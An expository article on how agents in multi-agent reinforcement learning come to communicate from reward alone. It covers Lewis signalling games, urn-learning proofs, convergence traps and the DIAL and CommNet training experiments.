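# Coordination learned from reward alone: what multi-agent reinforcement learning shows about its limits

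## Background: learning teams, rewards and messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several computer programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Often no agent sees enough of that environment to act well alone, so the designers give the agents a channel for messages. In early systems, people also defined what the messages meant. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, trace how researchers moved from these hand-written codes to learned ones, where the agents start with only a channel and work out how to use it while they train on a task. With learned codes, nobody has to foresee what the agents will need to tell each other. But as Chen and colleagues also point out, the resulting messages tend to fit one task and one reward, and are hard to interpret.

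### How one agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent's policy. A policy is the learned rule that turns an agent's observations into an action or a message. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, note that the policy often starts out as a random mapping and that the whole approach presupposes the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising a running total of rewards.

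One of the older update rules, REINFORCE, shows how little information passes through that number. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that, leaving discounting aside, reads

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h).$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the weights of the policy network, $\alpha$ for the step size, $G$ for the reward the agent went on to collect, and $b$ for a baseline, commonly an estimate of the expected value of $G$. The update makes action $a$ more likely the next time the history $h$ comes up if $G$ is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below. No term in the rule represents why the action was good or bad.

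### A team with private views and one score

For cooperative teams the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act at the same moments, each sees only its own slice of the situation, and the team as a whole receives one reward. In symbols the model is a tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma\rangle .$$

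$I$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states the world can be in. Agent $i$ chooses from its own actions $A_i$, and the choices together form a joint action $\mathbf{a}$. $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that the world then moves from $s$ to $s'$, and $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the single reward for the team. $\Omega_i$ contains the observations agent $i$ can receive, $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A local policy $\pi_i$ depends only on $h_i$, the agent's own history of actions and observations, and the joint policy is the product of the local ones:

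$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_{i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i).$$

Most of the difficulty comes from that product. What one agent has seen can affect another agent's choice only if it first appears in the other agent's own observations. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential, while finding the best policy for a single agent that sees the whole state takes polynomial time. He adds that no known learning algorithm for teams guarantees the best joint policy when each agent sees only part of the state.

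Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, add a message channel to the model. They define an alphabet $\Sigma$, which includes a null message for silence, and a cost $C_\Sigma$ for each symbol, and they split each agent's policy into one part for actions and one for messages. Counting messages among the actions and observations turns this back into a plain Dec-POMDP. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler version, in which the other agents observe a message but the message has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. It can therefore affect the reward only through what a receiver does with it.

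Goldman and Zilberstein prove that when the agents' observations together reveal the full state and every message has the same cost, no language does better than exchanging the raw observations. The theorem assumes that the agents share a language from the start, so it doesn't address how two agents without one might develop it.

### The guide and the driver

That problem arises even in a very small task. A guide sees which of four equally likely sectors (north, east, south or west) holds a goal. A driver cannot see the goal and must pick a sector to drive to. Before the driver moves, the guide may send one of four symbols (A, B, C or D), which can carry 2 bits. The team scores 1 if the driver picks the right sector and 0 otherwise. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys closely related referential games, in which a sender sees which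 of two pictures is the target and sends a symbol, and a receiver must then point to the target.

Write $\pi_G(m\mid g)$ for the probability that the guide sends symbol $m$ when the goal is in sector $g$, and $\pi_D(g\mid m)$ for the probability that the driver goes to $g$ on receiving $m$. The expected score is then

$$J=\tfrac14\sum_{g}\sum_{m}\pi_G(m\mid g)\,\pi_D(g\mid m).$$

If the guide's symbol does not depend on the sector, $J$ comes to exactly 1/4 whatever the driver does.

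An engineer could easily solve the task by giving both agents the same table, in which A means north, B east, C south and D west. The team would then score 1 from the first trial. This is hand-designed signalling, a protocol whose messages and meanings people fix before the agents train or go into use.

A reward-only learner gets much less information. The guide receives the sector as input and chooses one of four outputs. The driver receives a symbol and chooses one of four sectors. After each trial, both receive a reward of 1 or 0. The guide isn't told that the symbols relate to sectors, that different sectors need different symbols, or that the driver receives them. The driver isn't told that its input comes from an agent that can see the goal. After a miss, neither is told what would have been right. Even if both choose deterministically, each has 256 possible rules, which makes 65,536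 pairs, of which 24 score 1 on every trial.

### Why the learners unsettle each other

Suppose the goal is in the east, the guide happens to send C, and the driver happens to go east. The score of 1 is above the baseline of 1/4, so REINFORCE makes the guide more likely to send C for east and the driver more likely to go east on C. Coincidences like this can develop into a code. If the driver had gone west instead, both agents would have become less likely to repeat their choices, even though C was as good a symbol for east as any other. Foerster and colleagues note that the sender of a useful message gets a positive reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it, and that otherwise the sender learns not to send it again.

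The trouble goes beyond bad luck in single trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the general point as a formula. From the side of agent $i$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after its own action $a_i$ is an average of $T$ over whatever the other agents may do:

$$T_i(s,a_i,s')=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{b}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[\,T(s,(a_i,\mathbf{b}),s')\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents, $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies from which those actions come, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average. The other agents' policies are part of the formula, so whenever they learn, the world that agent $i$ faces changes. The term for this is non-stationarity. For the guide, the value of sending C when the goal is in the east is simply $\pi_D(\text{east}\mid C)$. If that probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 because the driver has been learning from other trials, the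 guide's estimate is out of date although the guide has done nothing differently. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) spells out, an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy and the environment both stay fixed, and the usual convergence guarantees for single learners then lapse.

How much this matters depends on the algorithm. In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and picks the action with the highest estimate. Amato regards it as an open question which assumptions would ensure that this converges, and to what. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE have stronger theoretical guarantees. If all agents update at the same time on the same trials, these methods converge under mild assumptions to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves, though the resulting code may still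 be poor.

### Protocols, conventions and coordination without messages

A protocol is a mapping from what a sender knows to messages, together with the receiver's matching responses. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides the sender's side into choosing which concepts to communicate and choosing how to turn them into messages. The guide has almost no choice about what to communicate, since only the sector matters, but it could turn the sector into a message in many ways.

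It is open because the symbols are interchangeable. Swapping A and B in both agents' tables leaves the team's score at 1, but swapping them in only one table makes the team fail whenever the goal is in the north or the east. Such a code is a convention, one of several equally good protocols, and it works only because both agents use the same one. Amato shows how the same problem defeats agents that have learned perfectly accurate values. Two agents each have two actions, and the team does best when their actions match. Considered separately, each agent's two actions have the same value, so an agent can't tell from its own estimates which one its partner will pick.

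For the same reason it matters with whom one tests an agent. Self-play means scoring agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play means scoring them with partners from a separate training run. Two guide-and-driver pairs can each reach 1 in self-play, and after an exchange of drivers score 0, if the two runs happened to settle on codes that disagree about every symbol. (Usage varies. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, discuss self-play and "mixed-play" under the question of which learning algorithms the agents use.)

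Agents can also coordinate without a message channel. Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish direct communication, by messages, from two other ways of sharing information. In indirect communication, one agent's action changes what another observes. For example, two robots may have agreed to meet at one place if the first sees the second at location A, and at another place otherwise. Alternatively, both agents may observe something that neither controls, such as the weather, and meet at one place in sunshine and another in rain. In the weather case the robots coordinate without passing any information to each other, so good teamwork is weak evidence of communication. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers often compare indirect communication with the way ants coordinate by leaving pheromones. Wittner also points out that indirect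 signals are often ambiguous, because the receiver has to distinguish deliberate cues from the ordinary effects of another agent doing its task.

### What it takes for a protocol to emerge

Lazaridou and Baroni call communication emergent when the symbols have no meaning and no rules of use at the start of training. As a test of the outcome, one can add that a protocol emerges if training from random initial values produces one that the receiver acts on. This definition concerns only behaviour and does not address whether the agents mean or understand anything.

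The sender and the receiver can fail separately. The guide may send a different symbol for each sector while the driver always goes north. Or the driver may be ready to go to a different sector for each symbol while the guide always sends C. Both teams score 1/4. A code can also be partial. If the guide sends A for north or east and B for south or west, a driver that uses the symbols can score at most 1/2. Agents built on large language models are a different case because they already know human language, so they may send a sensible message that they did not learn from the reward.

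### Two senses of "reward alone"

In reward-only training, the task score is the only feedback. In the strict sense, nothing else guides the messages. Each agent adjusts its own policy using its own observations, the messages it receives and the score, and treats its partner as part of the environment. Reinforced inter-agent learning, the first of the two methods that Foerster and colleagues propose, comes close to this when every agent has its own network. No real system is fully strict, because its designers always fix at least the number of symbols and the learning rule.

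In the loose sense, the score is still the only feedback, but the designer's choice of network, channel and training method may influence the messages considerably. The second method in the same paper, differentiable inter-agent learning, fits this sense. During training, the messages are real numbers, and the procedure passes the receiver's error back to the sender through what is called a differentiable channel. This error signal indicates to the guide both that a trial failed and how to change the message to reduce the driver's error. All of that information derives from the task reward. Even so, Lazaridou and Baroni argue that a continuous channel of this kind turns the agents into a single large network, and that only a channel of discrete symbols keeps the simulation genuinely multi-agent.

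Such methods depend on centralised training with decentralised execution. While the agents learn, the training program may pool anything it can access, including the true state, every agent's observations and the networks themselves. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations and messages. The typical case is training robots together in a simulator before sending them out separately. Wittner calls this arrangement the most commonly applied approach. Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it, so readers can learn little from the label alone about how much help the agents had.

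### What the designer may still supply

Maisonhaute and colleagues divide a multi-agent learning system into eight modules, including the reward, the communication mechanism and the mode of training. They complain that papers often present whole algorithms without making clear which modules their contribution changes. Five design choices matter most for learned signalling.

- The form of the network. The designer decides what the agents can remember and what they take as input. Foerster and colleagues, for instance, found it essential to feed each agent's last action and message back in at the next step.
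- The channel. This covers the number of symbols, their cost, who receives them, and whether errors can flow back through them. It also covers noise, which Foerster's team added to the differentiable channel during training and found essential for good performance. Some designs build in a mechanism for directing messages to particular agents, as *TarMAC* (2018) does.
- Shared parameters. All agents may use copies of one network, usually with an index number as an extra input so that they can specialise. This speeds up learning. It also means that an update from one agent's experience changes every other agent's policy, which separately trained partners could not count on.
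- A centralised critic. A critic is a second network that estimates how well things are going and so supplies a better baseline for the policy. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it has access to the global state while the policies and the messages train together. Amato warns that a critic which sees only the state, and not the agents' histories, is unsound when views are partial: it gives no credit for gathering information, because the state is the same whether or not an agent has learned anything about it.
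- A shaped reward. The designer may add payments for intermediate steps. Paying the driver for each metre of progress towards the goal puts the designer's knowledge of the task into the score, and one can still call the training reward-only in the loose sense. Paying the guide for sending informative symbols is another matter, since part of the feedback then concerns the messages themselves, and the training is no longer reward-only in either sense.

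## What proofs about signalling show that reward can and cannot settle

The guide and the driver play a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). Lewis was working on an old puzzle about how words could first get their meanings by convention, if people make conventions by agreeing on them and need language to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell on the absurdity of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" settling the word for a cow. Lewis replied that a convention can arise and last without any agreement, and he used the game to show how this might work for signals. The game is small enough that mathematicians can prove what simple learners will do in it in the long run.

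### Lewis's game

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes the game in general terms. The guide is a sender, the driver is a receiver, the sector is a state of the world, and the driver's choice is an act.

A signalling system, in Lewis's term, is a pair of rules that always earns the full payoff. A pair of rules is a strict Nash equilibrium if either player would do worse by changing its own rule alone. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, shows that the signalling systems are exactly the strict equilibria of the game. This explains why a code lasts once both sides use it, but not how they come to use the same one.

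Lewis's answer assumed that the players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. *Communication and Representation* (2020) remarks that he seemed to build a great deal into the model to get quite limited results. Where several codes would do, he expected players to pick one that stood out. Someone who finds a patch of quicksand, for example, might warn others by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger objects that passers-by must already see the scarecrow as standing for a person, so the example presupposes some of the meaning it should explain. In any case, none of the symbols A, B, C and D stands out to agents that have never used them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls this the "curse of symmetry", and he and others have replaced Lewis's reasoners with learners that respond only to success and failure.

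### Why 24 codes earn the same reward

The guide and the driver have 24 perfect codes, one for each way of giving the four sectors different symbols (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With eight sectors and eight symbols there would be 40,320.

The engineer's table is one of the 24. The following argument shows that the reward does not favour it.

1. The reward depends only on which sector holds the goal and where the driver goes. It does not depend on the symbol.
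2. Let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of the four symbols, and apply it to both agents. The guide now sends $\sigma(m)$ wherever it used to send $m$, and the driver responds to $\sigma(m)$ as it used to respond to $m$. The driver goes to the same sectors as before, with the same probabilities.
3. The expected score therefore stays the same:

$$J(\pi_G^{\sigma},\pi_D^{\sigma})=\tfrac14\sum_g\sum_m \pi_G(\sigma^{-1}(m)\mid g)\,\pi_D(g\mid \sigma^{-1}(m))=J(\pi_G,\pi_D).$$

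The sum runs over all four symbols either way, so reshuffling only changes the order of its terms.

4. Whether a person can read the code at sight depends on which symbol goes with which sector, and reshuffling changes that.

It follows that a readable code and its unreadable reshufflings earn the same reward, so the reward gives no push towards the readable one.

If the starting policies and the learning rule also treat all the symbols alike, every perfect code is equally likely to emerge. A successful run then has a 1 in 24 chance of ending on the engineer's table. Agents from two successful runs, trained separately, would score 1/4 on average in cross-play, which is no better than guessing.

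Someone with a record of the symbols used for three different sectors could still work out which of the 24 codes the agents had learned. The argument is only that we should not expect the reward to produce a code that people can read without such a record.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real systems can break the symmetry in several ways, and they don't all help a human reader.

Suppose that sending a symbol carries a penalty, and that the penalty is largest for D. If the four sectors are equally likely, every perfect code uses D on a quarter of the trials, so all 24 still earn the same reward. If the goal is in the north half the time, the codes that use D for north earn less than the others. Penalties can therefore favour symbols with low penalties for common events, but the symbol favoured for north need not be one that a person would expect. Penalties can also discourage signalling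 altogether. Huttegger points out that sending nothing may earn the most when signals carry penalties and many receivers never react to them.

The first premise fails if a symbol does something besides inform the driver. If the guide signals by moving, for instance, some movements may get in the driver's way. The reward then depends partly on which signal the guide uses, so relabelling the signals can change the score.

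Prior meaning breaks the symmetry between codes. Two agents that already know English would score just as well if both used "north" to mean south, but they start with the ordinary code, which already earns the full score.

The argument also assumes that both agents want the driver to arrive. If their interests are opposed, the sender may have reason not to inform the receiver at all.

### A trap at three quarters

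So far the comparison has been among perfect codes. The reward does distinguish these from worse ones, but learners that improve step by step may still get stuck. Suppose the guide and the driver have arrived at these rules:

| Goal | Guide sends | Driver's response | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | north or east, half the time each | 1/2 |
| East | A | north or east, half the time each | 1/2 |
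| South | B or C, half the time each | south on either symbol | 1 |
| West | D | west | 1 |

The team scores 3/4. It has enough symbols, but north and east share one while south uses two. Game theorists call this partial pooling.

Neither agent can do better by changing alone. If the guide sends B for east, the driver still goes south. If the driver goes east on B, it gains nothing, because the guide never sends B for east, and it misses the goal whenever the guide has sent B for south. A small joint change doesn't help either. If the guide sends B for east a tenth of the time and the driver goes east on a tenth of the Bs, success for east drops from 0.50 to 0.46, and success for south from 1 to 0.95. The agents would have to make a much larger change together to gain.

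Learners can still escape, because the score stays the same however the guide divides south between B and C. If the guide drifts towards using only C, the driver's response to B no longer matters, and that may drift too. If that response drifts to east, the guide can then gain by sending B for east, which raises the score to 7/8. Once the driver answers every A with north, the score is 1. Whether learners find this route depends on how much they keep drifting when drifting doesn't change the reward.

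### Learning with urns

Most of these proofs use the same learning rule, which needs only counts of past successes. Hu and colleagues call it Roth-Erev reinforcement, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) shows that researchers still use it. They usually picture it with urns of coloured balls.

The guide has four urns, one for each sector, and each urn starts with one A ball, one B ball, one C ball and one D ball. The driver also has four urns, one for each symbol, and each starts with one ball for each sector.

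1. The guide looks at the sector, draws a ball at random from that sector's urn and sends the symbol on the ball.
2. The driver draws a ball at random from the urn for that symbol and goes to the sector on the ball.
3. Both put their balls back. If the driver found the goal, each also adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. If not, the urns stay as they were.

If $V_n(g,m)$ is the number of balls for symbol $m$ in the guide's urn for sector $g$ after $n$ trials, the guide sends $m$ with probability

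$$\pi_G(m\mid g)=\frac{V_n(g,m)}{\sum_{m'}V_n(g,m')}.$$

Suppose that on the first trial the goal is in the east, the guide draws C and the driver draws east. The guide's east urn now holds two C balls out of five, and the driver's C urn holds two east balls out of five. The next time the goal is in the east, the chance of success through C is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, up from 0.0625. The other three symbols add 0.05 each, so the total chance is 0.31, up from 0.25. The chance of success for each of the other sectors drops slightly, to 0.2375, because C is now more likely to send the driver east. The team's expected score, averaged over all four sectors, rises from 0.25 to about 0.256.

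This is reward-only training in nearly the strict sense, because neither agent has access to the other's urns and no error signal passes between them. Hu and colleagues note that the players need not even know they are playing a communication game. Learning also slows down automatically, because one more ball changes the odds a lot in an urn of four but hardly at all in an urn of 10,000.

### Certain success with two equally likely states

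In the smallest version of the game, reward alone is provably enough for the players to learn to coordinate. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) study a game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, where every urn starts with one ball of each kind. They prove that the fraction of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two possible codes emerges with probability 1/2.

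The proof shows how a code can grow out of chance. Of all the balls in the sender's urns, let $x_{1A}$ be the share that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and define $x_{1B}$, $x_{2A}$ and $x_{2B}$ in the same way. Then consider

$$Q=x_{1A}x_{2B}-x_{1B}x_{2A}.$$

If both urns contain the same mix of A and B, $Q$ is zero and the signals carry no information. If A goes mostly with state 1 and B with state 2, $Q$ is positive, and under the opposite code it is negative. Argiento and colleagues show that the chance of success in the next round is

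$$\psi=\frac12+\frac{Q^2}{2D},$$

where $D$ is a positive quantity that also depends only on the shares. Any accidental link between states and signals therefore raises success above 1/2. On average, learning then strengthens that link, while the randomness of the draws keeps the process from settling at $Q=0$. The hardest part of the proof rules out an end at the edges, where, for example, one signal drops out of use.

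Because $Q$ is squared in the formula, $Q$ and $-Q$ give the same chance of success. Swapping A and B changes the sign of $Q$ and leaves $D$ unchanged, so this is the relabelling argument applied to a learning process. The reward drives the agents away from meaningless signals, and early luck determines which code they reach. If the urns start with unequal numbers of balls, the agents still learn to signal, but the two codes are no longer equally likely.

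### Weaker guarantees beyond that case

The theorem concerns the long run and puts no limit on how long learning takes. It also doesn't extend to larger games. Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners with three states, three signals and three acts could get stuck in partial pooling permanently. Their simulations suggested that this sometimes happened, but learning was so slow that they could not be sure.

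Hu and colleagues settled the question by proving that learning can converge to an imperfect code. Their result holds for any number of states and signals, provided that the states are equally likely. Under the same conditions, they also prove that the team's expected payoff never falls on average from one round to the next, and that it converges. If a line joins each state to every signal that continues to go with it, then the condition for a possible limit is that every connected cluster contains only one state or only one signal. The trap at 3/4 meets this condition, because north and east form a cluster with A, south forms one with B and C, and west forms one with D.

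With four sectors and four symbols, 24 of the qualifying patterns score 1, 144 score 3/4, and 16 score 1/2. In those 16, three sectors share a symbol. The urn learners have some chance of ending up in each qualifying pattern, but the theorem doesn't give the size of that chance, and it can't be inferred from the number of patterns.

In simulations, urn learners fail to reach a perfect code in about 9% of runs with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight, according to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021). Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, found that pooling becomes more likely when some states are more common than others. Failure rates also depend on how failure is defined. Barrett's later article *Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games* used 1,000 runs of a million plays each and counted a run as failed if its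 success rate was still below 0.8. That criterion counts a team stuck at 3/4 as failed, but not an eight-state team stuck at 7/8.

Huttegger reaches a similar result for populations. In his model, rules that earn above-average rewards become more common, whether by inheritance or by imitation. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population reaches a signalling system. With three or more states, a substantial share of starting populations ends in partial pooling. When there are two states and one is more likely than the other, some populations come to ignore the signals and always choose the act that suits the more common state. If that state occurs 90% of the time, these populations succeed 90% of the time without signalling, which could add only 10 percentage points.

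When there are three or more equally likely states, these failures still involve some communication. Huttegger reports Pawlowitsch's result that the stable outcomes in such games always transmit some information, though one signal may stand for several states or several signals for one. Huttegger adds that the imperfect outcomes are fragile, because random drift can move a population away from them along a path like the one described above, with no loss of reward. Urn learners are less likely to escape this way, because each new ball changes their behaviour less as the balls accumulate.

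A different learning rule can remove the traps altogether. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, attributes them to the sender consulting only the urn for the current state and ignoring what the signal already means in other states. In Shearer's alternative, the sender has one urn per signal, filled with balls for the states. It goes through the signals in a fixed order and uses the first one whose urn yields a ball for the current state. The receiver goes through its acts in a similar way. Shearer proves that when there are as many signals as states, this rule reaches a perfect code with probability 1, however many states there are and however unequal their probabilities.

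So the traps come from the combination of reward and learning rule, and a designer can do something about them. Reward can't determine which perfect code the agents learn, because every perfect code has the same payoff. Shearer found that different runs often ended with different codes, though the fixed order in which the sender tried signals introduced a bias. In a simulation with five unequally likely states, the sender used the signal it tried first for the most common state in 47.5% of runs, whereas an even spread would have given 20%.

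Larger teams are less well understood. Argiento and colleagues simulated a sender that observed one of four states and sent a separate signal to each of two receivers, both of which had to act correctly. They also simulated two senders with different partial views, and a chain with an intermediary. The agents always learned to signal, which is encouraging for teams that must send different information to different members. But these were simulations of very small games, and the designers had already fixed who could send signals to whom.

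### How hard the best joint policy is to find

Signalling games have a single step. For longer tasks, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, conference paper with a 2002 journal version) proves that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a given total reward within a limited number of steps. Even with only two agents, it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

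The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a few types of square tile can cover a huge grid, given rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The environment picks two positions on the grid and privately shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The reward is 0 if the two tiles could belong to one correct tiling and −1 if not. To be sure of never receiving −1, both agents' policies must encode the same correct tiling of the entire grid. Deciding whether the agents can always avoid −1 is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

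It follows that no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. Researchers usually mention a doubly exponential running time, which they expect but have not proved.

This worst-case result shows that some problems are intractable, but the guide and driver's problem clearly isn't one of them. The result concerns the exact optimum, so a learner might still find a policy that is good enough. It also applies to any method of finding the best policy, so an engineer designing a protocol by hand faces the same obstacle as a learning algorithm. And the tiling task gives the agents no way to talk. If they could tell each other their positions without losing any reward, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together, not tile the whole grid. The theorem is therefore a reason not to expect guaranteed optimal teamwork in general, but little follows from it about whether useful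 signals will emerge in a particular task.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the much broader proposal that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment could account for intelligence and its associated abilities, including language. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this relies too heavily on a single number. They show that Silver and colleagues do mean a scalar reward, one that can represent a weighted combination of goals or an attitude to risk. They also dispute Silver and colleagues' view that methods with several separate objectives are solutions for special cases.

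For signalling, what the rewards depend on matters more than how many there are. Suppose the team received four scores instead of one, each recording success in a different sector. In the 3/4 trap, the scores would show that north and east were doing badly, which could help a designer or a better learning rule. But relabelling the symbols would leave all four scores unchanged, so the 24 perfect codes would still score the same. A score for how well a person understood the messages would be higher for some codes than for others, and it would distinguish them even as one term in a single weighted sum.

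Even if Silver and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that reward determines which convention agents adopt. Their hypothesis suggests that capable agents will find some way to signal when signalling increases reward, but all 24 codes serve that purpose equally well. The urn proofs also show that a learner that responds only to reward can improve on average and still settle at 3/4 of the maximum, so "maximising" can overstate what such a learner does.

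In a richer world than the guide and driver's, reward could favour readable messages because agents would have to deal with people, as a defender of the hypothesis might argue. Suppose that on a tenth of the trials a person who knows only the engineer's table replaces the driver. The engineer's table still scores 1, while a code that differs from it on every symbol scores 0.9. The readable code is now the single best one, but a pair that has already settled on the other code may never reach it. If the guide alone switched to the engineer's table, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, because the usual driver would misread every symbol.

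## Training experiments: learned messages and learned addressing

The urn proofs concern one-step games with a few states. Since 2016, researchers have trained teams of neural networks on longer tasks, in which each agent sees a picture, a patch of a map or a few cells of a road grid. These experiments can show that a team learned to use its communication channel and how much its score improved. How much of the result came from the reward is harder to determine, because every design also builds in part of the messaging system, and some build in much more than others.

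### Messages as actions and messages as gradients

Foerster and colleagues trained similar networks in two ways. Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as another kind of action, so the network estimates the value of each possible message as well as each possible move, as in Q-learning. When the reward arrives, the learning rule corrects only the estimate for the message that the agent sent.

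In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the receiver's error flows back to the sender, so the training program can calculate in which direction to change the sender's real-valued message. If $E$ is the receiver's squared error, $m$ the message and $\theta$ the weights of the sender's network, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}.$$

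Suppose a guide and a driver have only two sectors, east and west. The driver estimates the value of going east as $0.5+0.2m$, and the guide currently sends $m=0.5$ for both sectors, so the driver goes east with an estimate of 0.6. If the goal is in the east, the reward is 1, so the error is $E=(1-0.6)^2$ and $\partial E/\partial m=-0.16$. A larger $m$ would have reduced the error. If the goal is in the west, the reward is 0 and $\partial E/\partial m=+0.24$, so a smaller $m$ would have been better. The guide therefore learns to send larger numbers for east and smaller ones for west, although the driver's starting weights made it sensitive to the message only by chance. A RIAL guide would have received only a 1 or a 0 for the message it sent.

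DIAL still works only if the driver's estimate happens to depend on $m$ at least slightly. Otherwise the gradient would be zero and the guide would learn nothing.

Foerster and colleagues use an even smaller game to show why the gradient helps. Two agents each see a random bit. The sender can send a one-bit message, the receiver then chooses between two actions, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the two random bits and the action together. As long as the receiver doesn't use the message, the sender's average reward is 0 whichever message it sends, so RIAL gives the sender no signal favoring one message over another. In DIAL, the gradient also depends on the receiver's bit and action, so the contributions from good and bad trials no longer cancel.

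### Prisoners and handwritten digits

The first test was a well-known riddle. A warden keeps prisoners in separate cells and each day takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can see the switch, flip it, and announce that every prisoner has visited the room. They all go free if the announcement is correct, but a wrong one is fatal. The agents received a reward of 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if nobody made one in time. The switch served as a one-bit message to whoever entered the room next.

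With three prisoners and six days, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, whether the agents shared one network or had separate ones. Foerster and colleagues worked out one of DIAL's strategies from 1,000 sampled episodes. After the second day, one position of the switch meant that one prisoner had visited the room, and the other meant that two had. The switch didn't need a position for three, because the third prisoner to visit would already have ended the game.

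The task is much harder with four prisoners and ten days. By Foerster and colleagues' formula, each prisoner then has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible policies. DIAL with a shared network did best, and DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL with a shared network. RIAL with separate networks, the closest of the four set-ups to strictly reward-only training, was the only one that failed with the larger team, doing no better than a team that could not communicate.

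The second test used pictures of handwritten digits. In one game, each of two agents saw a red or green digit and could send a single bit before choosing an action. The reward depended on the colour of the digits and on whether they were odd or even. The agents could earn more reward by communicating odd or even than by communicating colour, so they had to learn what to communicate as well as how. DIAL with a shared network found the better protocol, while RIAL fluctuated among worse ones.

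In the other game, each agent had to name the other's digit after five steps. Each agent could send one bit per step, but the last bit arrived too late to use, which left four bits to distinguish ten digits. RIAL failed to learn the task, but DIAL agents with a shared network developed a binary code for the digits. The reward came only at the end, but the gradient could travel back through the receiver's memory to the first bit.

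### What noise does to the code

DIAL trains with real numbers, but after training the agents may send only bits. A unit between the agents handles the change:

$$\hat m=\begin{cases}\text{Logistic}\big(\mathcal N(m,\sigma)\big) & \text{in training,}\\[2pt] 1 \text{ if } m>0,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{in use.}\end{cases}$$

During training, the unit adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to the sender's number and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, it converts the sender's number to a single bit.

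Without noise, a sender could use 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to mean four things. The receiver could tell them apart in training, but rounding would leave only two messages. Noise blurs neighbouring values, so the sender does better by pushing its numbers towards the two ends of the range, where squeezing them into that range makes the noise almost harmless. In the prisoners' riddle, Foerster and colleagues found that messages gathered in the middle of the range without noise, but split into two groups when noise was added.

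How much noise the agents need depends on how much they could gain by packing extra information into their messages. In the digit game, with a noise level of 0.5 and only one bit to send, the agents' score in use was about 0.7 of their score in training, because they had come to rely on distinctions that rounding removed. With four bits, they had enough room for the information and scored slightly higher in use than in training.

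So the rounding, not the reward, made these codes discrete, and the designers had to choose a noise level that prepared the agents for the rounding.

### CommNet's averaged broadcast

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, dropped the bits altogether. In their system, CommNet, every agent broadcasts a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and every agent receives the average of what the others sent:

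$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}h_{j'}.$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents, $h_{j'}$ is the hidden state of agent $j'$, and $c_j$ is what agent $j$ receives. The agents can repeat the exchange before they act. Errors flow back through the average to every sender, as in DIAL. Sukhbaatar and colleagues say that when agents cooperate fully, separate controllers are no different from parts of one large network, and they treat the team as one network.

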